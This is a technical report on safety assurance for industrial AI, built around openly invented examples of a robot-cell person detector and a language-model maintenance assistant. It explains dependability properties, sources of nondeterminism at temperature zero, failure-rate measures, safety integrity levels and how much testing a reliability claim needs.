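# Repeatability, reliability and the other properties that safety assurance requires of industrial AI

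## Safety assurance and the properties it asks for

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its stated use. It grew out of the building of bridges, mines, steam engines and railways, and engineers now practise it on aircraft controls, nuclear shutdown systems, process plants and factory robots. They rely on several properties: whether a machine behaves the same way twice, how often it fails, how it copes with poor conditions, whether anyone can check it against its requirements, and whether it stays sound after a repair. Engineers have settled ways of showing these properties for mechanical parts and ordinary software, but the methods are much less settled for machines that contain a trained model. A trained model is software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than written instructions.

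The rest of this report uses two invented examples, with invented figures. In the first, a robot arm loads castings in a factory cell. A neural network (a kind of trained model that is good at recognising things in images) classifies each picture from a camera above the cell as "person" or "no person". When a person enters, the system stops the arm. The network is frozen, meaning that its developers finished training it before the cell opened and its parameters no longer change in use. In the second, technicians at a chemical plant ask questions of a maintenance assistant, which drafts repair instructions using a language model (a trained model that produces text) on a vendor's cloud computers. The vendor updates that model whenever it chooses.

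### Hazard, risk and safety function

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm in the robot cell. A risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the arm, these are how often people step into the cell, how often the arm keeps moving when they do, and whether someone who sees it coming can step back.

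ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry some risk. They advise against using "safety" as a decorative adjective, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, given the current values of their society, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before any evidence can show that a machine stays below that level.

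ISO/IEC also rank the ways of reducing a risk. Designers should first try to remove the hazard by design, then add barriers and protective devices, and rely on instructions only for the risk that remains, since devices can fail and people may ignore what they read. Making the arm too light and slow to injure anyone would be a design measure. The camera system is a protective device. Stopping the arm when a person enters is a safety function, which means a function that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Standards grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously, using a scale of safety integrity levels.

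The maintenance assistant performs no safety function, because it does not stop anything or hold anything in a safe state. It can still contribute to harm, since a technician may open a line under pressure if the assistant's draft omits the step to drain it. Its output belongs with instructions, which ISO/IEC rank last among risk-reduction measures.

### A safety case in miniature

Engineers set out their reasons for believing a system safe in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety in a given application and environment. Because a safety case is specific to its application and environment, one written for a robot cell on the day shift gives little assurance about the same cell at night.

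Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the ingredients. Claims state properties of the system or its environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument connects them in steps, so that each claim rests on smaller claims or directly on evidence. A very small safety case for the robot cell could look like this:

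- Claim: on the day shift, the arm comes to rest before anyone who walks into the cell can touch it.
- Argument: the arm's reach ends one metre inside a yellow line. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second needs just over 0.6 seconds to cover that metre. The claim therefore holds if recognition and braking together take less than 0.6 seconds.
- Evidence 1: in 2,000 staged entries on the day shift, the network recognised the person within 0.2 seconds every time.
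- Evidence 2: in 300 braking tests with the heaviest casting in the gripper, the slowest stop took 0.3 seconds.

The times add up to 0.5 seconds, so the claim holds on paper, but the evidence for the two times differs in quality. Engineers understand why a brake takes 0.3 seconds, know that wear and load lengthen that time, and can inspect for both. The recognition figure rests almost entirely on 2,000 entries. Engineers cannot tell from the network's inner workings whether the next entry will have the same result if the person is carrying a large white panel in front of her.

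Real safety cases have many more steps, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company, publishes one notation for these diagrams in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021).

A safety case needs both verification, which checks that the system meets its requirement, and validation, which checks that the requirement is the right one. Suppose the requirement for the cell reads "the arm shall be at rest within 0.5 seconds of a person crossing the line". The tests above are evidence that the system meets it. However, a person running at three metres per second covers the metre in a third of a second, so the arm may hit them even though the system meets the requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation has no such guarantee because it depends on what engineers assume about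 the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby consider writing down those assumptions to be often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole process.

### The "-ilities" and the dependability taxonomy

Engineers call properties such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability the "-ilities". These are requirements about how well a system does its job, as opposed to what the job is. For example, "stop the arm when a person enters" describes a function, while a limit on how often the system may fail to do so is a reliability requirement. Informal lists of "-ilities" run to many dozens, with a lot of overlap, and different industries use the same word in different senses.

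An influential attempt to put them in order is that of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the outcome of an effort that a joint committee of computing societies had begun in 1980. Their umbrella term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. They give a second definition that is easier to apply: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes:

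- availability, or readiness for correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo modifications and repairs.

Security overlaps with this list, since it combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. Robustness is a secondary attribute that refines the main five. It means dependability with respect to faults from outside the system.

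Avižienis and colleagues hold that a system has these attributes only to a degree, because some faults are unavoidable, and that the attributes can conflict. Their example is the conflict between availability and safety, which can also arise in the robot cell. A camera system that stops the arm at every passing shadow protects people very well, but it also keeps the arm idle for much of the day, and a production manager will eventually want to switch the camera system off.

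The taxonomy also distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. For example, if the training images for the camera network contained nobody in white overalls, that gap is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. When a painter in white walks in and the network computes a low score for "person", that score is an error. If the arm keeps moving, the safety function has failed. If the network scores the next image correctly, early enough for the arm to stop in time, the error has passed without a failure.

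Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows its specification exactly but the specification describes the intended function badly, as in the case of the running person above.

Engineers can deal with faults in four ways: prevent them, tolerate them (by keeping the service going despite them), remove them, or forecast how many remain and what they are likely to do. Verification is part of fault removal. Engineers check the system, diagnose the fault behind any violation, correct it, and check again that the correction broke nothing else.

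### Two lists made for AI

The 2004 taxonomy covers computing systems in general, but two later groups drew up lists for AI. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), by a working group from the French aerospace, railway and car industries, lists eight "high-level properties" that a system based on machine learning should have in order to be certified: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. The group considered the eight together necessary but not sufficient.

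The other list comes from defence rather than industry, but much of the vocabulary is the same. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, contains 45 numbered properties. They range from reliability to national sovereignty, and many come with a suggested measure. The table compares the properties that matter most for industrial safety.

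| Property | Avižienis and colleagues | Delseny and colleagues | TAID Working Group | Meaning from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Not listed | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Probability of performing the required function without failure for a stated time or number of demands, under stated conditions |
| Repeatability | Not listed | Not listed | Precision of repeated measurements with the same operator, place and equipment | Closeness of results when the same system runs again on the same input under the same conditions |
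| Reproducibility | Not listed | Not listed | Degree to which the same inputs and process yield the same or a similar model | Closeness of results when something about the conditions changes, such as hardware, site or team |
| Robustness | Dependability with respect to external faults | Working despite abnormal or unknown inputs; also, equivalent responses to similar inputs | Keeping up performance under any circumstances | Degree to which performance holds up when inputs or surroundings depart from the normal ones |
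| Predictability | Not listed | Not listed | Stakeholders can make reliable assumptions about the output | Degree to which people can foresee failures, for example from the system's own stated confidence |
| Verifiability | Not an attribute; verification is part of removing faults | Ability to determine that an implementation meets its requirements | Not listed; "testability" comes closest | Degree to which someone can determine that a system meets its stated requirements |
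| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Ability to extend or improve a system while it still meets the unchanged requirements | Ease of keeping software running and adapting it | Ability to change a system while it keeps meeting the requirements that have not changed |
| Traceability | Not listed | Not listed | Ability to track data and events from development to retirement | Ability to link a behaviour, test result or claim to the exact data, model version and requirement behind it |

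Only maintainability and robustness appear in all three lists, and robustness is secondary in the oldest. The two AI lists share five names: explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness and specifiability. The TAID Working Group took its definition of specifiability, the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely, almost word for word from Delseny and colleagues.

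The same name can also stand for different properties. Delseny and colleagues call a system resilient if it continues to operate after a fault or error, whereas the TAID Working Group uses the term for a system that recovers quickly after an incident, and suggests measuring this by the mean time to recovery. A camera system that goes blind for ninety seconds and then restarts would do rather well on the working group's defence definition, even though it could not detect anyone who entered the cell during those ninety seconds.

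The difference matters most for reliability. The TAID Working Group's suggested measures of it include performance on unfamiliar data, resistance to deliberately altered inputs, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. These measures are useful, but they fall under robustness and predictability in the senses given above, and a team could report all of them without stating how often the camera system misses a person. Reliability in the older sense, continuity of correct service, is measured directly by that figure, so the older sense suits a safety case better. The defence definition of robustness requires performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests can establish, whereas a safety claim holds for stated operating conditions. The broader of the two senses of robustness in Delseny and colleagues avoids this problem, and their definitions of maintainability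 and verifiability also fit a safety case well.

Neither AI list defines safety itself, although the TAID Working Group classes self-protection, autonomy, certification and sovereignty as "safety properties". The omission is understandable because safety depends on the use and the surroundings as well as on the machine. A safety argument draws on the properties in the table, but none of them alone amounts to safety. For example, a perfectly repeatable system can make the same dangerous mistake every time. None of the three lists includes validity, the degree to which a requirement or test captures what matters for safety in actual use. Validity is the aim of validation, which Avižienis and colleagues treat as checking the specification.

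### How a trained model differs from written code

Conventional software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. The program that drives the robot arm, for example, contains a line that closes the brake if the stop signal is on. A reviewer can read that line, connect it to a requirement, and work out what happens in each case. Delseny and colleagues contrast this with machine learning, in which data rather than instructions determine a component's behaviour.

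The camera network begins as a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect images of the cell and label each one "person" or "no person". A training program runs an image through the formula, compares the answer with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. In the notation of Delseny and colleagues, the training set pairs inputs *x*ᵢ with correct answers *u*ᵢ, and training is a search for parameters *θ* that bring the function *h*_θ as close as possible to the true relation between the two. The developers then apply the trained formula to new images, which is called inference.

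Delseny and colleagues distinguish three types of error that can make the result differ from the true relation ("error" here has its statistical meaning, not the one in the dependability taxonomy). Approximation error occurs when the chosen family of formulas contains no exact match. Estimation error occurs because the training images are only a sample, so the formula that fits them best may not be the one that fits the world best. Optimisation error occurs when the search settles on good parameters without finding the best ones. In the robot cell, estimation error is probably the main concern, because a bigger network or a longer search will not supply the missing pictures of people in white overalls.

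A frozen model's parameters do not change during inference. Delseny and colleagues excluded models that keep learning in operation from their study, because they considered learning that ends before the system enters service a reasonable first step towards certification. Freezing keeps a model the same only until its next update. The language model behind the maintenance assistant may well be frozen between updates, but after each update the technicians are working with a different model, and they may not have been told.

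Freezing a model also does not make it understandable, and classical assurance depends on understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its central tenet as near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are, and how the design eliminates or mitigates them. Following a proposal for certifying civil aircraft in the United States, they divide verification into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification, and that any part of the implementation not required has no unacceptable effect. All three are hard to carry out on a neural network. Reviewers can inspect its millions or even billions of parameters, but no single parameter represents "person", and no reviewer can separate the parameters that serve the requirement from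 those that encode an accident of the training images, such as the shadows people happened to cast under the ceiling lamps.

Large conventional programs are also hard to understand. Engineers have an established way of dealing with this, which is to separate the few parts that matter for safety from everything else and keep those parts small. They can do this in the system around a neural network, but hardly inside the network itself. Researchers have linked some clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this progress in 2024 but judged it still some way short of what assurance needs. The plant can't even try this approach on the maintenance assistant, because the vendor holds the parameters.

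The engineers of both systems therefore have to rely much more on evidence from outside the model, namely what it did when they ran it, on which inputs, and under which conditions. This evidence supports a claim about future behaviour only if the future system behaves like the one they tested.

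## Repeatability, reproducibility and determinism

A system can behave differently than it did in testing even if nobody has changed it. It may give two different results when run twice on the same input. Laboratory instruments have the same problem, and the terms for it come from measurement science.

### The terms in measurement science

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) is a standard for organisations that test and measure things. ISO notes that repeated tests on apparently identical items, in apparently identical circumstances, generally give different results, because nobody can control every factor that influences a measurement. It defines precision as the closeness of such results to each other. Repeatability is precision when the same operator applies the same method with the same equipment in the same place, within a short time. Reproducibility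 is precision when different operators apply the same method in different places with different equipment. ISO treats these as two extremes, with intermediate conditions between them in which only some factors change. The definition of reproducibility in the table above covers any stated change, so it includes the intermediate conditions.

ISO's basic model of a result *y* has three terms:

*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

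Here *m* is the general mean, *B* is the part of the bias specific to one laboratory, and *e* is random error. Only *e* varies when one laboratory repeats a measurement, but *B* also varies when many laboratories take part. The total variance is then the sum of the variances of *B* and *e*.

Suppose a laser scanner in the robot cell measures the distance to a fixed post, and its repeated readings have a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two readings will differ by less than about 14 millimetres in 95% of cases (1.96 × √2 × 5). ISO calls this figure the repeatability limit. A difference of 10 millimetres between two readings is therefore no reason to think that the post has moved. If scanners of this type also differ from one another, with a standard deviation of 12 millimetres, then readings from different scanners have a standard deviation of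 √(5² + 12²) = 13 millimetres. The corresponding limit is about 36 millimetres, and it applies when an engineer replaces the scanner and compares new readings with old ones.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) gives very similar definitions in its International Vocabulary of Metrology. The JCGM notes under *repeatability condition of measurement* that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only with respect to a specified set of conditions. It also asks that a specification of reproducibility give, as far as practical, the conditions that changed and those that did not. By this rule, "The camera network's results are reproducible" is incomplete. Someone can check a more specific claim, such as "The results are the same on the replacement computer, with the same software and the same images."

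Precise results can still be wrong. ISO uses "trueness" for the closeness of the average result to the true value, and "accuracy" for trueness and precision together. A scanner that always places the post 20 centimetres too far away, give or take a few millimetres, has good repeatability and poor trueness.

### The terms applied to AI

ISO limits its definitions to measurements that give a single value on a continuous scale. The definitions fit the camera network's score for "person" reasonably well, but apply only by analogy to the yes or no that the system derives from that score and to the text that the maintenance assistant produces. The natural measure for these outputs is the share of repeated runs that agree, and somebody has to decide what counts as agreement. Two drafts of a repair instruction might have to match word for word, or only contain the same steps in the same order.

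AI standards give these terms less prominence. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the trustworthiness part has headings for robustness, reliability and predictability, among others, but none for repeatability or reproducibility. The TAID Working Group nevertheless credit that standard for their definition of repeatability, which closely follows measurement science. Their definition of reproducibility departs from measurement science because it is about training a model again.

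The working group defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, which matches the definition that BIS, the Indian standards body, quotes from ISO/IEC in a draft standard. The definition combines two separate properties, because a system can behave consistently without behaving as anyone intended.

Determinism is stricter than repeatability. A deterministic system gives exactly the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. The laser scanner is not deterministic, though its repeatability may be good enough for its job. A program that uses random numbers can be deterministic if its developers record the seed, which is the number that starts the random-number generator, and count it as part of the input.

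A trained model can be deterministic even though it is statistical. Training sets its parameters statistically, but once they are frozen, the model applies fixed arithmetic to its input. If it gives varying results, the cause is either how the software carries out the arithmetic or a deliberate random choice. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) contrasts conventional software, which it calls deterministic, with systems that select outputs "typically based on confidence levels and hence not in a deterministic way". That conclusion does not follow, because picking the output with the highest confidence is a comparison of numbers.

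### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Language models usually involve a deliberate random choice. They generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

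In practice it often does not. In September 2025, an AI company published an explanation and a remedy in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum of 1,253.4 needs five. The total of several numbers can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds them. Thinking Machines illustrate this with 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

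(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The company also added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Rounding alone does not make results vary, because a computer that always adds in the same order always rounds in the same way. In some programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the order can change from run to run, because many cores share the work and add their contributions to a total in whichever order they finish. This is a common explanation for varying results, but according to Thinking Machines, the programs that compute a language model's output do not work this way. Their short demonstration program multiplies the same two matrices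 a thousand times on a GPU and gets exactly the same result every time.

They say the cause is batching. A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, to keep its processors busy. The way its software divides up the additions depends partly on the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can work out a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. Either method gives the same result every time, but the two methods round differently.

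Thinking Machines computed one row of a matrix product by itself and then again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results should have been equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The example is extreme because the calculation adds very large positive and negative numbers that almost cancel out.

If a technician at the chemical plant asks how to replace a pump seal at three in the morning, the server may process her request almost alone, while at ten it may process the same request together with dozens of others. She cannot see this difference. The content of the other requests does not enter her answer, but their number affects the rounding. Thinking Machines point out that the server can still count as deterministic, since it would give the same outputs for exactly the same set of requests. For the technician it is not deterministic, because other people's requests are not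 part of her input. A claim of determinism therefore needs to state what counts as the input.

The difference in rounding usually has no effect, because one token scores well above the rest. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order. Each later token depends on all the text before it, so the two answers can diverge from then on. For example, one draft might begin with "Close the inlet valve" and another with "Drain the line".

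### A thousand answers to one request

Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large language model that anyone can download. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would be identical in fewer than 8% of cases. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

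Both statements are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The figure of 80 counts differences in wording, some or all of which may be harmless. It also comes from one request to one model, and a shorter answer would have left less room for differences. For the maintenance assistant, a more useful figure would be how many of 1,000 drafts omit the step to drain the line. If nearly all the drafts were identical but a handful lacked that step, the result would be more repeatable but much more worrying than if no two drafts were identical and all of them contained it.

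To fix this, Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of the batch by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication, and attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention was the hardest to rewrite. Standard software divides a long list evenly into as many parts as will keep the cores busy, so a list of 1,000 elements might become four parts of 250. The modified software fixes the size of the parts instead, so it always divides that list into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many requests there are. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

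The deterministic software was slower. Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, running on a single GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention program took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company attributes much of the slowdown to code that nobody had yet optimised heavily, so the gap may well shrink. But the plant could not make these changes itself, because the model runs on the vendor's computers. Even a deterministic service would give identical answers only until the vendor's next update.

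The robot cell can avoid this source of variation if a computer beside it runs the camera network and processes one image at a time, because the batch size then never changes. The engineers still need to keep the processor and the software the same. Thinking Machines note that a different GPU or software version may return a different value in their own examples. An image whose score was very close to the dividing line between "person" and "no person" could then be classified differently. The engineers can test this reproducibility by running a stored set of images on the old setup and the new one.

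### Repeating the training

Repeating a model's training is different from rerunning the trained model. Training usually begins with random parameter values and presents the examples in a random order. Both depend on the random seed, so changing the seed produces a different model even with the same data and program.

Training with the same seed does not always produce the same model either. During training, the software works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. For the attention operation in this backward pass, widely used software needs 40% more arithmetic to avoid adding numbers in the order their calculations finish, according to Thinking Machines. Developers who choose the faster method accept some variation between runs. Finishing order can therefore explain variation in training, although it does not explain variation in the finished model's output.

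Small numerical differences can also have large effects in training. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The software that generated the attempts and the software that computed the updates to the model rounded differently, so they gave slightly different probabilities for the same text. Without a statistical correction for this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. When the company made the two programs produce identical probabilities, training ran smoothly without the correction.

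The main concern for safety is that two models from the same training procedure can have the same test score but different weaknesses. Suppose the developers of the camera network train it with two seeds, and each version classifies 1,990 of 2,000 test images correctly. One version's ten errors are all on blurred images, while the other's are all on images of people carrying large panels. Both score 99.5%, so a developer who looks only at the score has no reason to prefer either. In a factory where fitters carry panels through the cell every day, the second version is far more dangerous.

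*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes this problem in applications that include computer vision and medical imaging. It reports that models can perform equally well on held-out test data and still behave very differently in use. The paper calls the cause underspecification, meaning that the data and the test score leave many models equally acceptable. Something arbitrary, such as the seed, then determines which one the developers get.

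Test evidence for one model does not carry over to another model trained by the same procedure. The TAID Working Group accept a retrained model as a reproduction if its results are similar "according to specified similarity criteria", and an equal test score would be a weak criterion. If the factory loses the model file and the developers train a replacement, they should test it as a new model. The working group also suggest calculating a checksum, a short code derived from the file, after training and comparing it before each run. If the checksums match, the installed model is the tested one.

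Retraining with several seeds can still be useful before the developers choose a model. If ten versions agree on nearly everything but disagree about people carrying panels, the training data probably contains too few examples of them.

### The argument for determinism

Traditional software engineering largely assumes determinism. Santhanam and colleagues describe each unit of a program as having a known expected behaviour, and treat any deviation from it as a defect. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) has a separate heading for "probabilistic and non-deterministic systems" among the challenges of testing AI. The case for requiring determinism in a safety function rests on what engineers need to do with tests, incidents and deadlines.

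A single test of a deterministic system shows what the system does with that input. If the camera network recognises a person in a stored image today, it will recognise the person in the same image next year, provided that nothing else has changed. A test is much less conclusive when the system is nondeterministic. A system that misses the person in one run out of ten on the same image will pass a single test 90% of the time and ten tests in a row about 35% of the time. This is a particular problem after a repair, when engineers rerun the case that failed and cannot tell whether the repair worked or the system passed by chance.

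However, the guarantee covers only inputs that recur exactly. A program that reads one stop signal has two possible inputs, on and off, and an engineer can test both. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, because the light, the person's position and the sensor noise all change. None of the 2,000 staged entries in the robot cell's safety case will recur exactly. To rely on them, engineers need reason to believe that the network gives similar outputs for similar images. Determinism does not provide that reason, because a deterministic network could recognise a person in one image and miss her in the next, after she has moved one centimetre.

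The need to investigate incidents is a more convincing reason. If the arm strikes someone, investigators can feed the stored images to the frozen network and get the same scores it computed at the time. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the brightness or the panel in the person's hands, to find out what made the difference. But an investigator who resubmits a technician's question to the maintenance assistant may get a draft the technician never saw. To repeat the original calculation, the investigator would need to know how the server batched the request, and the plant has no record of that. Keeping every draft preserves what the technician read, but it doesn't let the investigator repeat the calculation to find out why the assistant produced it.

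Recognition needs a firm time limit because the safety case for the cell allows less than 0.6 seconds for recognition and braking together. Engineers sometimes call a program with bounded response times "deterministic" too, but this is separate from giving identical outputs. A program that gives the same answer every time can take longer when the computer is busy, and a program that makes random choices can still finish within a fixed time. The camera network's response time is probably easy to bound if the network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image on a computer that does nothing else. A language model's response time is harder to bound because it grows with the length of the answer. Making software deterministic can also make a deadline harder to meet, because it can slow the software down, as it did with the modified Qwen software.

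### Two test cases

Suppose the camera network is fully deterministic and misses the woman with the white panel every time she enters. If she crosses the cell ten times a shift, the safety function fails dangerously ten times a shift. Running the network again on the same image does not help, nor does adding a second computer with the same model, because both repeat the mistake. Determinism helps only after someone notices the problem, because the engineers can then reproduce the failure at will, look for its cause, retrain the network and check the new version on the same images.

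Suppose another system makes some of its choices at random and fails on one demand in a billion, with the same probability for every person and every entry. A company with 1,000 such cells and 1,000 entries a day in each would have a million demands a day and expect about one failure every 1,000 days. This system is far safer than the deterministic one, even though nobody can predict which entry it will fail on. It is also fairer in a sense, because no single person bears all the risk.

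Safety engineering already accepts systems of this kind. The stopping time of mechanical brakes varies slightly from one use to the next, and electronic parts fail unpredictably. Safety integrity levels also allow for rare dangerous failures. Strictly requiring every safety function to be deterministic would exclude the safer of the two systems and admit the more dangerous one.

The disadvantage of the randomised system is that its failure rate is very hard to establish. No factory can stage billions of entries, so a figure of one in a billion would have to come largely from an argument about how the system works. Engineers may be able to make that argument for a random-number generator with known properties, because they understand the source of the randomness, but they cannot easily make it for a language model whose answers vary with the load on a remote server. If the randomised system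 did fail, investigators might also be unable to tell rare bad luck from a fault that will cause more failures.

Determinism makes evidence easier to collect and failures easier to study, but it does not make behaviour safe. The factory has good reason to require it for the camera network, where it takes little effort because the model is frozen and has its own computer. For the maintenance assistant, the plant would probably gain more from a simple check that every draft for a pressurised line includes the step to drain it than from determinism, even if the rest of the wording varies.

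## Reliability as a measured rate of failure

A machine can give the same result every time and still fail often, so a safety case also needs a figure for how often it fails. Engineers express this figure as a reliability, a failure rate or a probability of failure on demand, depending on what the machine does.

### The basic measures

Let *T* be the time until a system next fails. Its reliability over a period *t* is the probability that it gets through the period without failing:

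*R*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*)

If a working system is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running, it has a constant failure rate *λ*, and

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

The mean time to failure is then 1/*λ*. For repairable systems, engineers quote the mean time between failures, which strictly speaking includes the repair time.

Suppose the safety function in the robot cell fails dangerously once per million hours on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one dangerous failure in a year is 1 − e^(−0.00876), or about 0.9%. The mean time to failure is 114 years, but the chance of getting through 114 years without a failure is only 37%. A company with 1,000 such cells should expect almost nine dangerous failures a year.

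A failure rate suits equipment that runs continuously. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends the probability of failure on demand for a safety system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. It adds that a rate per flight may suit aircraft controls better than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

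Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a formula for the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) of a program that always responds to the same demand in the same way:

PFD = Σ *O*(*x*) · *P*(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible demand *x*. *O*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on that demand and 0 otherwise. *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next demand is *x*. These probabilities form the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of demand occurs in use.

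In the robot cell, each entry by a person is a demand. Suppose the network misses half of the people who carry large white panels and recognises everyone else. In a factory where one entry in 1,000 involves a panel, the PFD is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. In an identical cell next to a fitting shop, where one entry in 20 involves a panel, the PFD is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is fifty times higher even though the network is the same.

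### What a reliability claim has to state

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, specified operating conditions, and documented evidence.

A measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose applying failure rates and mean time between failures to AI, and demonstrate their framework with status data from providers such as OpenAI. Such data mainly show whether a service is up. The maintenance assistant could have an excellent record by that measure and still regularly omit the step to drain the line. Harmless failures, such as stopping the arm for a shadow, also need to be counted separately from dangerous ones.

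A person or device, which software testers call the oracle, must also decide whether each result was a failure. For the robot cell, a sensor on the arm can show whether it stopped in time. For the maintenance assistant, an experienced technician might have to read every draft. If she overlooks one missing step in five, the measured failure rate will be 20% below the true rate.

Evidence of reliability has to reflect the operating conditions. Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will occur in use. The strangest cases are useful for finding faults, but the share of them that fail is not the failure rate in service. Engineers can use such tests to estimate that rate if they correct for how often the cases occur in use. For example, they could stage 1,000 entries with panels and then give the results the small weight that panels have in the operational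 profile.

Counting faults cannot replace either kind of test. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, sets targets for these measures. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. If a safety function acts no more than once a year, which the standard calls low-demand mode, the target is an average probability of dangerous failure on demand. If it acts more often, or continuously, the target is a frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

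| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are not interchangeable. People walk into the robot cell far more than once a year, so its safety function belongs in the right-hand column. There, one dangerous failure per million hours is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If someone enters every hour, that rate allows one missed person per million entries, yet a PFD of one in a million would be better than SIL 4 in the left-hand column. The target also covers the whole function from camera to brake, so the network's failures can account for only part of the permitted rate.

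### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose engineers want to show that a system fails on no more than one demand in *N*. They run *n* independent tests that follow the operational profile and see no failures. If the true probability of failure were exactly 1/*N*, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n*/*N*)

For 95% confidence, the chance that a system at the limit passes must be no more than 5%, which requires *n* to be at least *N* × ln 20, or about 3*N*. A system worse than the limit would then have less than a 5% chance of passing. The same calculation works for hours instead of demands.

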